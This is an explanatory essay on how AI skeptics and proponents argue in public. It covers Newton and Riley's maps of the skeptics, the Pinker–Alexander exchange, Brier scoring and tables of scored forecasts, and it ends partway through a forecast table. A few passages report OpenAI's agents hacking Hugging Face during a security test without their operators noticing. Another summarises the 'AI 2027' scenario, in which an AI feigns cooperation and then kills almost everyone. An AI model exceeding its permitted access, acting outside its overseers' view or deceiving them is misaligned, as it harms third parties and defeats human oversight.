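# How well skeptics and proponents of AI argue in public: evidence, forecasts and lasting disagreement

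## Who the skeptics and proponents are, and how a debate can be judged

The public debate over artificial intelligence (AI) is about what AI systems can do, how quickly they will improve and how much harm they may cause. Researchers have had versions of this debate for decades. It reached a mass audience after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in 2022, and politicians, investors, journalists and artists now take part. Most of it concerns large language models (LLMs), which are programs that learn from huge collections of text to predict what comes next, and agents built on them, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that matches people across most mental work, though definitions differ. Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses people.

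A skeptic in this debate doubts AI's present abilities, its speed of progress or its extreme risks. A proponent believes AI is, or soon will be, very powerful, and may welcome or fear that. Both groups count as proponents because, as Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* points out, "boosters" and "doomers" alike proclaim the technology's power. Some people belong to both groups. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote late in 2026 that superintelligence is arriving and that people may lose control of it. In the same post, which Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports, he wrote that he strongly believes a good outcome is possible, but that it probably requires the whole industry to change course.

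The argument intensified in September 2026. On September 8, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of gambling with people's lives, as Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) recounts. Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. Skeptics responded within days, and much of the ensuing debate was hard to follow because the participants were answering different questions.

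### Three questions in one argument

A person who says "AI is overhyped" may mean that today's chatbots make too many errors to trust, that progress will stall, or that talk of extinction is fantasy. These are separate claims about what AI can do now, how fast it will improve, and how dangerous it is, and evidence on one may have no bearing on another. If a chatbot miscounts the letters in a word, that is evidence about its present reliability, but it is weak evidence about the systems of 2030 and no evidence about whether criminals can already use the chatbot for fraud.

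Gary Marcus, professor emeritus of psychology and neural science at New York University, is probably the best-known skeptic. In a New Year interview with *The Asia Business Daily* (아시아경제), a South Korean newspaper, he called LLMs pattern recognizers that struggle in unfamiliar situations. He thought AGI was possible, but only after new ideas, including combining neural networks with older AI that works on explicit symbols and rules. He did not expect extinction, but he regarded serious harm through disinformation, bioterrorism or military miscalculation as realistic. He held to that position through the autumn. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, dismissed Coxon's scenario. Less than a month later, Moriarty (2026), in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*, reported his warning that AI will cost lives and that self-regulation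 will not prevent it.

This is consistent, because an unreliable system can hurt people through its errors, for instance when an army uses a model that invents facts to choose targets. Someone who doubts that AI will advance quickly can also favor acting now. In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, Marcus wrote that he would bet a lot on diminishing returns from LLMs but would not bet the species on it, and that even a 5% chance of being wrong is reason to prepare now.

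Jerry Kaplan, an entrepreneur and adjunct lecturer at Stanford, holds nearly the opposite position. The political scientist Yascha Mounk, interviewing him, described him as someone who has argued that something like AGI may already be here. Yet Kaplan called extinction by AI "a made-up risk" and compared it to the risk of an alien landing. He does think AI products can do a lot of damage, and he compared them to a toy whose maker never realized that a child could choke on it. When OpenAI's agents hacked the software platform Hugging Face during a security test, he blamed the people who had designed the test.

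Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, holds a third combination of views, expecting AGI soon while finding defects in current systems. In December 2025 he estimated that AGI was five to ten years away, and some months later he put it at 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. The defects he identifies, such as the inability to keep learning, patchy memory and basic errors of logic, are similar to those Marcus describes. The two men disagree far more about how soon engineers will fix these faults than about whether they exist.

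Some combinations of answers are inconsistent. Someone who expects no superintelligence before 2060 cannot consistently give a 10% chance that a superintelligence kills everyone by 2036. Present harms do not depend on superintelligence, which is why people who doubt AGI are often still alarmed about AI.

### Attempts to map the camps

In *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, published in Platformer in December 2024, the technology journalist Casey Newton tried to sort AI's critics into two groups. The piece grew out of a conference in Berkeley, where he noticed a gap between people who build or study AI and people who criticize it in newsletters and on social networks. He wrote that the insiders believe AI is "real and dangerous", while the outsiders believe it is "fake and sucks". He sided with the insiders. By "real" he meant that AI is a genuine innovation that can sustain a large industry.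 As evidence he cited ChatGPT's 300 million weekly users, the quarter-trillion dollars that technology companies planned to spend on infrastructure in 2025, and a file he keeps of uses such as detecting tuberculosis from a patient's voice.

Newton described the opposing belief as a chain of reasoning. In this view, LLMs predict text and do not understand concepts as people do, and making them bigger brings shrinking gains. These limits are permanent, so investors will never recover their money, and superintelligence is distant if it comes at all. Newton associated this view with Marcus, though he acknowledged that Marcus does not exactly say that AI is fake and sucks.

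Benjamin Riley, a self-described skeptic who writes about AI in education, replied about a week later. In *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?* (Riley, 2024), he divided the skeptics into eight wings and gave Marcus his own entry because Marcus fits several.

| Wing | What its members doubt or object to | Some of the people Riley names |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive science | That bigger LLMs alone will lead to AGI | Melanie Mitchell, François Chollet |
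| Neuroscience and linguistics | That fluent language amounts to understanding | Ev Fedorenko, Kyle Mahowald |
| Art and literature | AI's effect on what people express by making things | Ted Chiang, Jane Rosenzweig |
| Education | Inflated promises, and machines that do students' thinking | Audrey Watters, Dan Meyer |
| Social scholarship | Companies that use AI for private gain at society's cost | Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender |
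| "Neo-Luddite" commentary | The business model and the effect on labor | Ed Zitron, Brian Merchant |
| "Princeton School" | That AI is powerful enough to kill everyone | Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor |
| Technical | The mystery around how the systems work | Simon Willison, Sean Trott |

Riley asked of each wing whether its members think AI is fake or that it sucks. He answered no for seven wings and "Kind of" for the neo-Luddites. He reported that when he pressed Newton to name skeptics other than Marcus, Newton offered only Zitron and the website Pivot to AI, both of which Riley places in the neo-Luddite wing. If Riley is right, Newton mistook one part of the movement for the whole. Willison (2024), a programmer whom Riley listed in the technical wing, thought the description of that wing sounded right.

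Riley's map has limits, some of which he admits. He drew it from people he knows or reads, and he gave no numbers for the wings. Newton was writing partly about an audience, the people who tell one another online that the bubble is about to burst, and a list of scholars and journalists cannot show how large it is. Riley also sorts mostly by profession and concern, so two members of one wing may disagree about when AGI will arrive.

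The bigger problem with Newton's two labels is that they cover only two of four possible positions. "Real or fake" is a question about ability, "dangerous or not" is a question about harm, and each has two answers. Newton also left one of his two positions vague. Marcus, who called the choice a false dichotomy, belongs roughly under "weak and dangerous". Many others fit under "real and fairly safe". Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has claimed that AGI already exists, according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, and he is a leading voice against a slowdown.

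Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who considers advanced AI a grave threat, classified skeptics in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) by the reason for their supposed mistake: no expertise, expertise in the wrong field, a professional habit of doubt, ignorance of the literature, familiarity with only weak arguments, or a financial interest. Because he assumes that the skeptics are wrong, his classification cannot help decide whether they are. He likened denial of AI risk to denial of climate change. But he conceded that the evidence about future superintelligent systems is weaker, because nobody can test a system that does not exist, and he preferred to call doubts about those systems "skepticism" rather than "denial".

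In September 2026, journalists grouped people in the AI debate by what they wanted governments and companies to do. eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP that Africanews also carried, divides them into doomers, accelerationists and a cautious middle. The New York Times' *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington* adds a category for people who have shifted, including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. These groupings help readers follow a fight over legislation, but they are misleading about what people believe. AFP lists Huang beside Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field who thinks warnings of existential danger are overblown and who, according to Riley, has also said that LLMs "suck". The two men agree on policy but disagree sharply about the technology. AFP's scheme also has no category for people who mainly doubt what AI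 can do. One philosophical scheme, which sets skeptics against "transformationalists", sorts people by their background assumptions instead.

### Four tests of a debate

The participants can be judged on how they argue, though not yet on whether they were right about 2036. The epistemic quality of a debate is how well it tracks the truth, and four tests help assess it: currency, accuracy, calibration and responsiveness.

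Currency means that a claim about AI rests on the systems that exist when someone makes it. A claim based on outdated systems fails this test even if it happens to be true of current ones. The available systems change every few weeks. Late in 2026 the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, named GPT-6.2 Astra as the latest frontier model, but he still mostly used Claude Opus 5.5 because he found the new model smarter but in many ways less useful. To pass the test, anyone who says "AI cannot do this" therefore needs to have looked at the best systems available for the task, which may not include the newest release.

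An argument is accurate if its checkable statements are true. A customer who complains that a café has doubled the price of its coffee is inaccurate if the price rose by a tenth. Checking facts is harder when the result helps an opponent. After Coxon resigned, some of his detractors spread falsehoods about how long he had worked at Anthropic, and someone called him an entry-level employee. Marcus, who thinks Coxon is wrong about extinction, corrected them, pointing out that Coxon had spent more than two years on a technical team at OpenAI.

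Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30 of the 100 days they gave a 30% chance of rain, and poorly calibrated if it rains on only half the days they gave a 90% chance. Calibration can't be checked without numerical probabilities, which many public statements about AI lack.

Participants in a debate are responsive if they answer the argument their opponent actually made and change their view when the evidence calls for it. Newton was only partly responsive to Marcus. He wrote to Marcus before publishing and printed several of Marcus's answers, including the statement that AI will definitely improve. But he also tied Marcus to the view that superintelligence may never come, which Marcus had contradicted in the same correspondence. Marcus began his rebuttal with four points on which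 he agreed with Newton, and much of the rest answers Newton's argument directly. For instance, he objected that a model can get the exact examples its critics published right and still make errors of the same general kind.

### How to score a forecast

A forecast needs resolution criteria before anyone can say whether it came true. These are rules, fixed in advance, that state what must happen, by what date, and which source settles it. "It will be a hot summer" has no resolution criteria, but a forecaster could supply them by saying instead, "The airport weather station will record 35 degrees on at least five days before September 1."

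Public claims about AGI mostly resemble the first kind. Huang's claim rested on a modest definition, an AI agent that builds a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, put himself at "70 to 80%" of the way to a system that can do almost any intellectual task people do on a computer. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus require robust and flexible competence in unfamiliar settings, and deny that high scores on benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) establish it. They could all watch the same system at work and each claim to have been right. Skeptics' predictions have the same weakness. Newton quotes Marcus as saying that AI "will soon flame out", with no date for "soon" and no measure of "flame out".

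Where a question does have criteria and the forecaster gives a probability, the usual measure is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. Write the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, subtract it from the probability, square the difference, and average over all the questions:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

A Brier score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Someone who answers 50% to every question gets 0.25. Because the formula squares each error, a confident mistake raises the score far more than a hesitant one.

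Two forecasters each answer ten questions about whether AI will pass some milestone by the end of the year. One says 10% every time, and the other says 40%. If one of the ten events happens, the first forecaster has one gap of 0.9 between forecast and outcome, and nine gaps of 0.1. The squares of these gaps are 0.81 and nine times 0.01, which sum to 0.90 and average 0.09. The second forecaster has one gap of 0.6 and nine of 0.4, so the squares sum to 1.80 and average 0.18. If four events happen, the second forecaster has the lower average.

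| Events that happen, out of ten | Score for always saying 10% | Score for always saying 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.24 |

The score also rewards honest forecasts. If the true chance of an event is p and a forecaster says q, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term comes from chance, which no forecaster can avoid. The second is zero only when q equals p, so shading a forecast away from p for effect makes the expected score worse.

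A single hit or miss proves little about a forecaster. If 40% is exactly the right probability for a question, the event still fails to happen six times in ten, and each time the forecaster who said 10% gets a better score than the one who said 40%. Over ten such independent questions, the worse forecaster still comes out ahead about one time in six, and over a hundred, less than one time in a hundred. But questions about AI are seldom independent, since one strong new model can settle several of them in a week, so ten successes in a row may be little more evidence of skill than one. People also tend to publicize their hits, so a famous correct prediction means little without a count of the forecaster's other predictions.

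Forecasts of extinction are hard to judge this way. If humanity is still here in 2036, Hubinger's lower figure of 10% will score 0.01, and a skeptic's forecast of one in a thousand will score almost exactly zero. That gap is too small to vindicate either of them. If humanity is extinct, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. Michael Vermeer, who studies the security risks of new technologies at the research organization RAND, goes further in the L.A. Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026). He calls such figures prophecies, because each depends on critical assumptions that nobody can test. That seems right, but it applies equally to a figure close to zero. Forecasters on either side can, however, test the nearer steps in their accounts, such as whether AI systems will reach a stated level of ability by a stated date.

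## The case that skeptics argue from outdated or wrong facts

One explanation for what is wrong with the debate is that skeptics have their facts wrong. The strongest version of this charge applies even to careful, unbiased skeptics. AI systems have improved for years, so anyone who forms an opinion of them and then stops looking will usually underestimate them. People who use the systems every day notice the improvements without trying, but people who have decided that chatbots are useless have little reason to open one again, so their mistake tends to last. It also distorts how they judge forecasts. If you believe that today's models can't do simple arithmetic, a forecast that they will soon do scientific research sounds absurd, and you may not bother to read the argument for it.

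The charge covers claims that were true when a skeptic learned them but are now outdated, as well as claims that were never true.

### How quickly a true statement expires

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. François Chollet, whom Riley counts among the skeptics, designed it with colleagues. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The best AI score rose from 3.0% in May 2025 to 84.6% in February 2026 and 92.5% in July 2026.

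A critic who wrote in May 2025 that the best AI fails 97 of every 100 such puzzles was right. By February 2026 the claim was badly wrong, and a book sent to the printer with it in summer 2025 could have been out of date within weeks of going on sale. Even a critic who updated the figure in February would have been citing twice the true failure rate by July.

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, recalls in his piece *2023* that he and his colleagues once tried OpenAI's GPT-2 on basic classification tasks for policy research, and it failed. By 2023, models could do those tasks easily. A colleague who had left after the failed trial could have truthfully repeated the story for years and misled people about what newer models could do.

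Few AI abilities have improved as fast as the one ARC-AGI-2 tests, and engineers work hard on prominent tests, so its scores show how quickly a claim can become outdated, but not how quickly most claims do. The claim that language models sometimes state falsehoods with complete fluency was true in 2022 and is still true. Whether a particular skeptic is arguing from outdated facts depends on whether their argument relies on claims that have expired or on ones that still hold.

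### Pinker and Alexander, 2022 to 2026

Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, doubts that AI threatens human survival. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, thinks it might well kill everyone. Their disagreement is a good test of whether skeptics argue from outdated or wrong facts, because it has lasted through several generations of models and each man has had to account for what he said about earlier ones.

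In June 2022 Alexander and Gary Marcus argued in public about whether large enough language models could do all human intellectual work. Pinker discussed the same question by email with both of them and several others. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who took Alexander's side, wrote in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* that Pinker and Marcus were more impressed by the blunders of GPT-3, then OpenAI's best-known model, while he and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities.

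Marcus had noticed that GPT-2 and GPT-3 gave wrong answers to simple counting questions, such as how many trophies are on a table after someone puts down two and then adds another. Alexander argued that larger successors would get such questions right, and by his account Pinker guessed that they would not. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, could answer them correctly.

Alexander clearly won that point, and those who said the simple errors would stay were wrong. But this doesn't refute those who said in 2022 that size alone would not be enough, because Marcus's objection to Newton about published examples applies here too, and size was not the only thing that changed. OpenAI also trained GPT-4 on human ratings of its answers, and companies later trained models to reason step by step before replying.

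Only some of Pinker's claims about AI in early 2023 could go out of date. According to Alexander, he pointed out that the models of the day could not work out that a person alive in the morning and in the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that AI would "improve exponentially". A reader commenting on *Steven Pinker on ChatGPT and AGI (Feb 2023)* complained that Pinker's picture of AI was going out of date, and gave translation as an example. The reader reported having just had a conversation with a chatbot that switched between Indonesian and Spanish, which would have been unimaginable four years earlier.

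But in *Will ChatGPT replace human writers* (2023), a Harvard Gazette interview from the same month, Pinker made an argument that a better model would not disprove. He said that people who fear a new technology imagine the worst it can do and forget the countermeasures. He expected readers to grow wary of text generated by language models, professions to adopt rules, and engineers perhaps to find ways to mark or detect such text.

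#### Pinker's letter of September 26

On September 20, 2026, Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate, saying Pinker had called people like him "paranoid and preposterous" often enough. Pinker declined six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026). He thought formal debates with an audience vote reward put-downs, and that bets should be about verifiable predictions. He apologized for any inadvertent offense and denied ever calling Alexander names. He still considered most doom scenarios preposterous, beginning with the "paperclip maximizer", an imaginary AI that turns everything, including human bodies, into paperclips because somebody told it to make as many as possible.

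In the letter, Pinker also admitted that he had underestimated how capable language models would become and had not foreseen how recklessly companies would release them. This account comes from *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家 that relays a report by The Decoder. According to the article, he added that many of the people driving that race came from the group that had been warning about it. He took seriously the dangers of bioterrorism, cyberattacks and AI agents without proper constraints, and he wanted careful safety engineering, independent oversight, accountability and human control.

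Pinker's facts here are much more up to date than they were in 2022. His argument no longer depended on the models being weak, and he said openly that he had been wrong about them. But the concession about recklessness probably weakens his case more than the one about ability, because he argued in 2023 that countermeasures would arise, and AI companies are among those who would have to take them.

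The letter does worse at responding to the other side's argument. Pinker objected that the paperclip story confuses intelligence with a desire to dominate. Singal explains in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* that people who fear AI use the story to argue that AI could be dangerous without malice. The imaginary machine takes control only because control helps it make paperclips, and control would help with many other goals too. An AI's lack of desire for power is therefore not a good objection to the argument, though there are good ones, such as doubt that a real system would pursue one goal so single-mindedly.

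Pinker gave no probability when he used the word "preposterous", so nobody can check its calibration. His checkable statements mostly hold up. His claim that he had never publicly disagreed with Alexander is defensible despite their 2022 exchange, because that was partly by private email and the published debate that Aaronson hosted was between Aaronson and Pinker.

#### Alexander's reply of October 6

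Alexander agreed that live debates are bad for finding the truth. He said he had wanted one anyway, because he considered Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable" and wanted to read it back to him on stage. He then addressed the four arguments in Pinker's letter in order.

Pinker opened by arguing that doomers treat intelligence as a single quantity that one can extrapolate from animals to people to a godlike machine. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander replied that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense of the word, and that his case needs no deeper philosophical claim. He quoted Pinker's doubts from 2019, 2022 and 2023 to show that Pinker had used the same reasoning each time and had always been wrong.

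He also offered evidence that mental abilities are correlated. People who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others, and researchers have found similar patterns in rats, primates and birds. For AI, he cited a study by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which one common factor accounts for about 80% of the variation in models' benchmark scores. To show what he thought was wrong with Pinker's argument, he recalled a 2017 joke paper. It "proved" that machines could never be larger than humans, since a thing can be long but thin, or wide but light, even though a cruise ship is larger than a person.

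The joke is an effective reply to anyone who says that comparing intelligence is meaningless, but a weaker reply to Pinker's point about observation and experiment. A mind that outscores every chemist on every exam may still have to wait for a reaction to finish, and we can't tell from exam scores how much that delay would hold it back.

Alexander's letter makes a strong case that skeptics' facts are outdated, since it sets dated quotations beside what later models did. He is less careful about accuracy. He wrote that an internal OpenAI model had "recently solved Navier-Stokes", a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow, presenting a company's claim as an established result. He also applied the 80% figure to scores on "any benchmark", but it describes a set of benchmarks as a whole, and individual ones can differ. And he read Pinker's doubt about exponential improvement as a belief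 that improvement was implausible, though a person can expect steady progress and still doubt that it will be exponential.

The letter's main inference is also weaker than its tone suggests. Alexander argued that each generation of AI should by default be better than the last, and that nobody has a compelling reason to think progress will level off just below human ability. That is a good answer to someone who is sure progress will stop there. But nobody has shown that it will level off far above human ability either, or when AI would surpass humans. Alexander wrote only that this would happen "at some point", which gives no date to test.

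#### Pinker's answer of November 23

Pinker (2026) replied at much greater length in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, which opens by quoting "AI 2027", a scenario that Alexander and others published in April 2025. In one of the scenario's two endings, a superintelligent AI appears cooperative for years, then kills almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. Pinker was more responsive here than he had been in September, because he was attacking a story that his opponent had helped to write.

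Pinker then confused its dates. He said that Alexander had given no date for extinction, but that the authors' most likely year was 2027, then about six weeks away. That was their most likely year for the arrival of extremely capable AI, and the passage Pinker had just quoted puts the killing in 2030. He did report that the authors' median estimates were later than 2027, but a reader could easily think that they expected the world to end within weeks.

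Pinker's criticism of Alexander's probabilities was stronger. He cited two posts in which Alexander put the chance of extinction by AI at one in five and at one in three. Such numbers are hard to test without a date or a method. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026) reports that Pinker called them "moods with decimal points". That is fair to anyone who treats 20% as a measurement, but less fair to someone who uses a number to say "unlikely, but far too likely to ignore", which words alone often fail to convey. Pinker returned to the origin of such estimates four days later, in a podcast episode that Shermer (2026) introduced in *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up*.

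Robbins, who wrote her verdict as a parody of Ayn Rand, noticed how much the two men agree on. Both think that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it, and neither wants a ban. They still disagree about what kind of thing AI is. In 2022 they disagreed about whether the next model could count trophies, and that model settled the question. A new model could not settle their present dispute that way, because both already expect it to be very capable.

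### Why people fall behind

Pinker had better access to information than almost anyone, and he still underestimated the models. Most people have less information, and many have never used the best systems. In September 2024, companies began selling "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before they answer and were much better than ordinary chatbots at mathematics and programming. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Sam Altman wrote that until then fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users, and only 7% of those on its standard paid plan, had used a reasoning model on a given day. Within days of the release, those shares rose to 7% and 24%, largely because GPT-5 could switch to reasoning by itself. So for almost a year, someone could have used ChatGPT every day and formed an honest opinion of it without seeing what the best models could do.

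Many people are also mistaken about how chatbots work. In a 2025 poll for the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, 45% of respondents thought that ChatGPT looks up an exact answer in a database, and another 21% thought that it follows a script of prewritten replies. Someone who pictures a database may trust an invented quotation, because a database wouldn't make one up, and may also assume that the program could never solve a problem nobody had solved before.

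The poll isn't evidence about skeptics in particular, since enthusiasts may hold the same beliefs. It also doesn't show that better information would change anyone's mind about extinction. Singal thinks the average person now has an exceptionally hard time following the field because progress has been so fast and intelligent people flatly contradict one another about what it means.

Academic publishing adds its own delay. In February 2026, *Nature Medicine* published a trial by Bean and colleagues in which 1,298 people in Britain used chatbots to identify possible conditions in invented medical cases. The models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all from 2024. A newspaper reader who learned from the trial that "AI" gives poor medical help was learning about systems nearly two years old.

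The same trial also shows how a critic can cite an old model and still have a point. Working alone, the models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using them did so in fewer than 35%, no better than people who relied on their usual sources. Users left out important details and sometimes ignored good suggestions. A newer model might prompt users with better questions, but a higher exam score alone would not fix these problems, because the models already identified conditions well on their own.

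### Two numbers that were wrong

Some popular criticisms of AI were wrong from the start. In *Empire of AI* (2025), a history of OpenAI that criticizes the industry, the journalist Karen Hao wrote that a data center Google had planned in Cerrillos, a municipality in Santiago, Chile, could use more than a thousand times as much water as the municipality's entire population of about 88,000.

Andy Masley, a blogger who has written extensively about AI's environmental impact, challenged the figure in November 2025. He estimated that the data center would have used about 22% as much water as the residents, which made the book's figure about 4,500 times too high. Most of the error came from confusing liters with cubic meters, which are a thousand times larger. Hao acknowledged the error and corrected it.

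A short calculation would have suggested that the thousandfold comparison was wrong. Google's plans allowed for up to 169 liters a second, or about 5.3 billion liters a year. Shared among 88,000 residents, that is about 166 liters per person per day, an ordinary amount for household use. If Google's use were a thousand times what the residents consumed, each resident would have had less than a glass of water a day for drinking, cooking and washing.

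Hao deserves credit for correcting the number. Part of her complaint still holds, because a dry region can fairly object to a single building that uses a fifth as much water as a town. But the false number made a local planning dispute look like proof that AI is draining the world's water. The error got through the editing of a widely reviewed book, perhaps helped by motivated reasoning among readers who already disliked the industry.

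The other number is the claim that 95% of corporate AI pilots fail. It comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a report that the NANDA project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) released in the summer of 2025. Newspapers repeated it, investors worried about it, and skeptics cited it as proof that the boom was hollow. The report gave these shares of companies:

| Kind of AI tool | Investigated it | Ran a pilot | Put it into successful use |
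|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Custom or task-specific tools | 60% | 20% | 5% |

The 95% comes from the bottom right-hand cell, which shows that only 5% of companies had put a custom tool into successful use. But the 95% includes the 80% of companies that never piloted such a tool, so it isn't a failure rate. Among companies that ran a pilot, 5 out of every 20 succeeded, a failure rate of 75%. For general-purpose chatbots, 40 out of every 50 succeeded, a failure rate of 20%.

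Even these figures are rough. The researchers interviewed people at 52 organizations, surveyed 153 business leaders and reviewed about 300 public announcements. They counted a tool as successful if users or executives said it had made a marked and lasting difference. The report itself blurred the distinction between companies and pilots, so journalists were only partly to blame. NANDA was not hostile to AI, since it develops infrastructure for AI agents, and its report argued that companies needed tools that could remember and learn.

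A failure rate of 75% for custom tools is still high, and a skeptic could have made an honest case with it. But the report did not support the broader conclusion that workers had found AI useless, because employees at more than 90% of the companies surveyed said they regularly used their own chatbot accounts for work.

*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) rejects as "clearly false" another common criticism, that AI companies talk about extinction to raise their share prices, distract from present harms or bring in rules that would shut out competitors. Alexander answers that researchers without company ties are just as worried, and that several company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. This is good evidence that they did not invent the fear for profit. It doesn't rule out that companies also find a sincere fear useful when they lobby, so "clearly false"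 is right about a plot but too strong for this milder suspicion.

### Criticisms that a better model would not answer

Many skeptics could concede that their facts about AI's capabilities are wrong or outdated and still keep their main objection. In Mounk's *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, Kaplan says he can't categorically rule out that AI will wipe out humanity, but he thinks biological warfare and perhaps nuclear war deserve more worry. Showing him a better model wouldn't change his mind, because he already believes the models are good.

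Prospect objects that journalists assume the people who build AI must know best what it will do, and quotes the linguist Emily Bender on how the news constructs expertise. Knowing how to train a model does not make someone an authority on pandemics, economies or governments, and most extinction scenarios involve all three. This objection does not depend on the latest scores. Critics who raise it still need to know what the systems can do, because being right about who counts as an expert does not make them right about the systems' abilities.

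The L.A. Times column that quoted Michael Vermeer makes a similar argument, and here the facts matter. It argues that talk of extinction distracts from job losses and the environmental damage of data centers. It also reports that Vermeer and his colleagues at RAND studied how AI might cause extinction through nuclear weapons, pathogens or changes to the climate, and found that each route would require human action and face serious obstacles. RAND published that work in 2025, so its assumptions about what AI agents can do should be rechecked, but its findings about how hard it is to kill everyone with nuclear weapons will take much longer to go out of date.

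The column is wrong to say that the AI systems that ran wild in 2026 were still under their handlers' control. Singal reports that OpenAI learned of its agents' July attack on Hugging Face only when Hugging Face told it. People who don't know what a system is doing are not controlling it in any useful sense. The column is right that humans set up the test and failed to watch it, but that concerns who was responsible and does not show that anyone was in control.

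Skeptics also reply that the old faults remain. Models still invent facts and make logical errors that a child would not, as even Demis Hassabis concedes. This rebuts the claim that the systems are reliable, but it is a weak answer to people who fear them, since AI agents have done plenty of damage despite being unreliable.

### How Marcus's predictions turned out

If skeptics relied mainly on outdated facts, their predictions should fail. Marcus has made more predictions than most, many of them with dates. The dozen below come from his newsletter, a magazine essay and a social media post. He gave no percentages, so nobody can calculate a Brier score, and rating the predictions involves some judgment.

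| Made in | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | GPT-4 will still often state falsehoods fluently | Hit. OpenAI said so when it released the model |
| December 2022 | Programmers won't be able to connect GPT-4 reliably to other software | Mostly a miss. OpenAI added a feature for this in June 2023, and many products used it |
| December 2022 | 2023 may bring the first death linked to a chatbot | Probable hit. A Belgian man killed himself after long talks with one, though the cause is disputed |
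| March 2024 | No GPT-5 in 2024, or a disappointing one | Hit. It came out in August 2025 |
| March 2024 | Several companies will match GPT-4 and fight over prices | Hit |
| March 2024 | No massive advance in 2024 | Disputed. The first reasoning models appeared that September |
| August 2024 | The AI bubble may be about to collapse | Miss |
| January 2025 | No AGI in 2025 | Hit, on most definitions |
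| January 2025 | Agents will stay far from reliable, except perhaps in narrow uses | Partly right. Many programmers came to rely on them |
| January 2025 | The value of major AI companies may start to fall in 2025 | Miss. OpenAI's rose from $157 billion in October 2024 to $500 billion a year later |
| January 2025 | 2025 may bring a large cyberattack in which AI plays an important part | Arguable hit. Anthropic reported that state-backed hackers had used Claude against about 30 organizations |
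| September 2026 | AI will not kill all humans by 2030 | Open |

Six of the predictions were right, counting two of them generously. Three were wrong, two had unclear results, and one is still open. The open prediction is the claim in the title of Marcus's reply to Jacob Coxon.

Marcus's record is better than his opponents usually admit, but several of his correct predictions were easy. "Hallucinations will continue" and "AGI will not arrive this year" are predictions of little change, which are usually right over a single year. The cyberattack prediction was bolder, and he marked it as low confidence at the time. The table omits his most famous claim, made in March 2022, that deep learning was "hitting a wall", because it had no deadline and no measure. Progress since then is strong evidence against that claim. Marcus can reply that some of the progress came from adding new techniques to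 language models, which is roughly what he had said the field would need.

Two of his three misses were about money. He knew that the models made things up, and he was right that they would continue to, but he wrongly assumed that customers and investors would lose patience as a result. He made that mistake even though his facts about the models' faults were current.

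## The case that proponents claim more than the evidence shows

Critics say that proponents announce what AI has done, or will soon do, before the evidence is in. This can be true even of proponents who are honest and right about the direction of progress. People who build AI see promising results months before outsiders can test them, and they are tempted to describe a good demonstration as a finished ability and to treat a trend as grounds for predicting a date. If the ability arrives years late, few listeners go back to check the original claim. But people make decisions based on these dates, and a student who avoids a profession because an expert said it would disappear in five years cannot easily start again if the expert is wrong.

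### Ten predictions and their deadlines

The predictions below come from Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist; Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and founded the AI company xAI; Sam Altman of OpenAI; and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

| Who and when | Wording | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, November 2016 | "Within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists" | November 2021 | Miss |
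| Musk, April 2019 | "Next year for sure, we'll have over a million robotaxis on the road" | End of 2020 | Miss. Tesla had none |
| Altman, March 2021 | In five years, programs that can think "will read legal documents and give medical advice" | March 2026 | Hit |
| Musk, March 2024 | "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year" | End of 2025 | Miss, by his own later statements |
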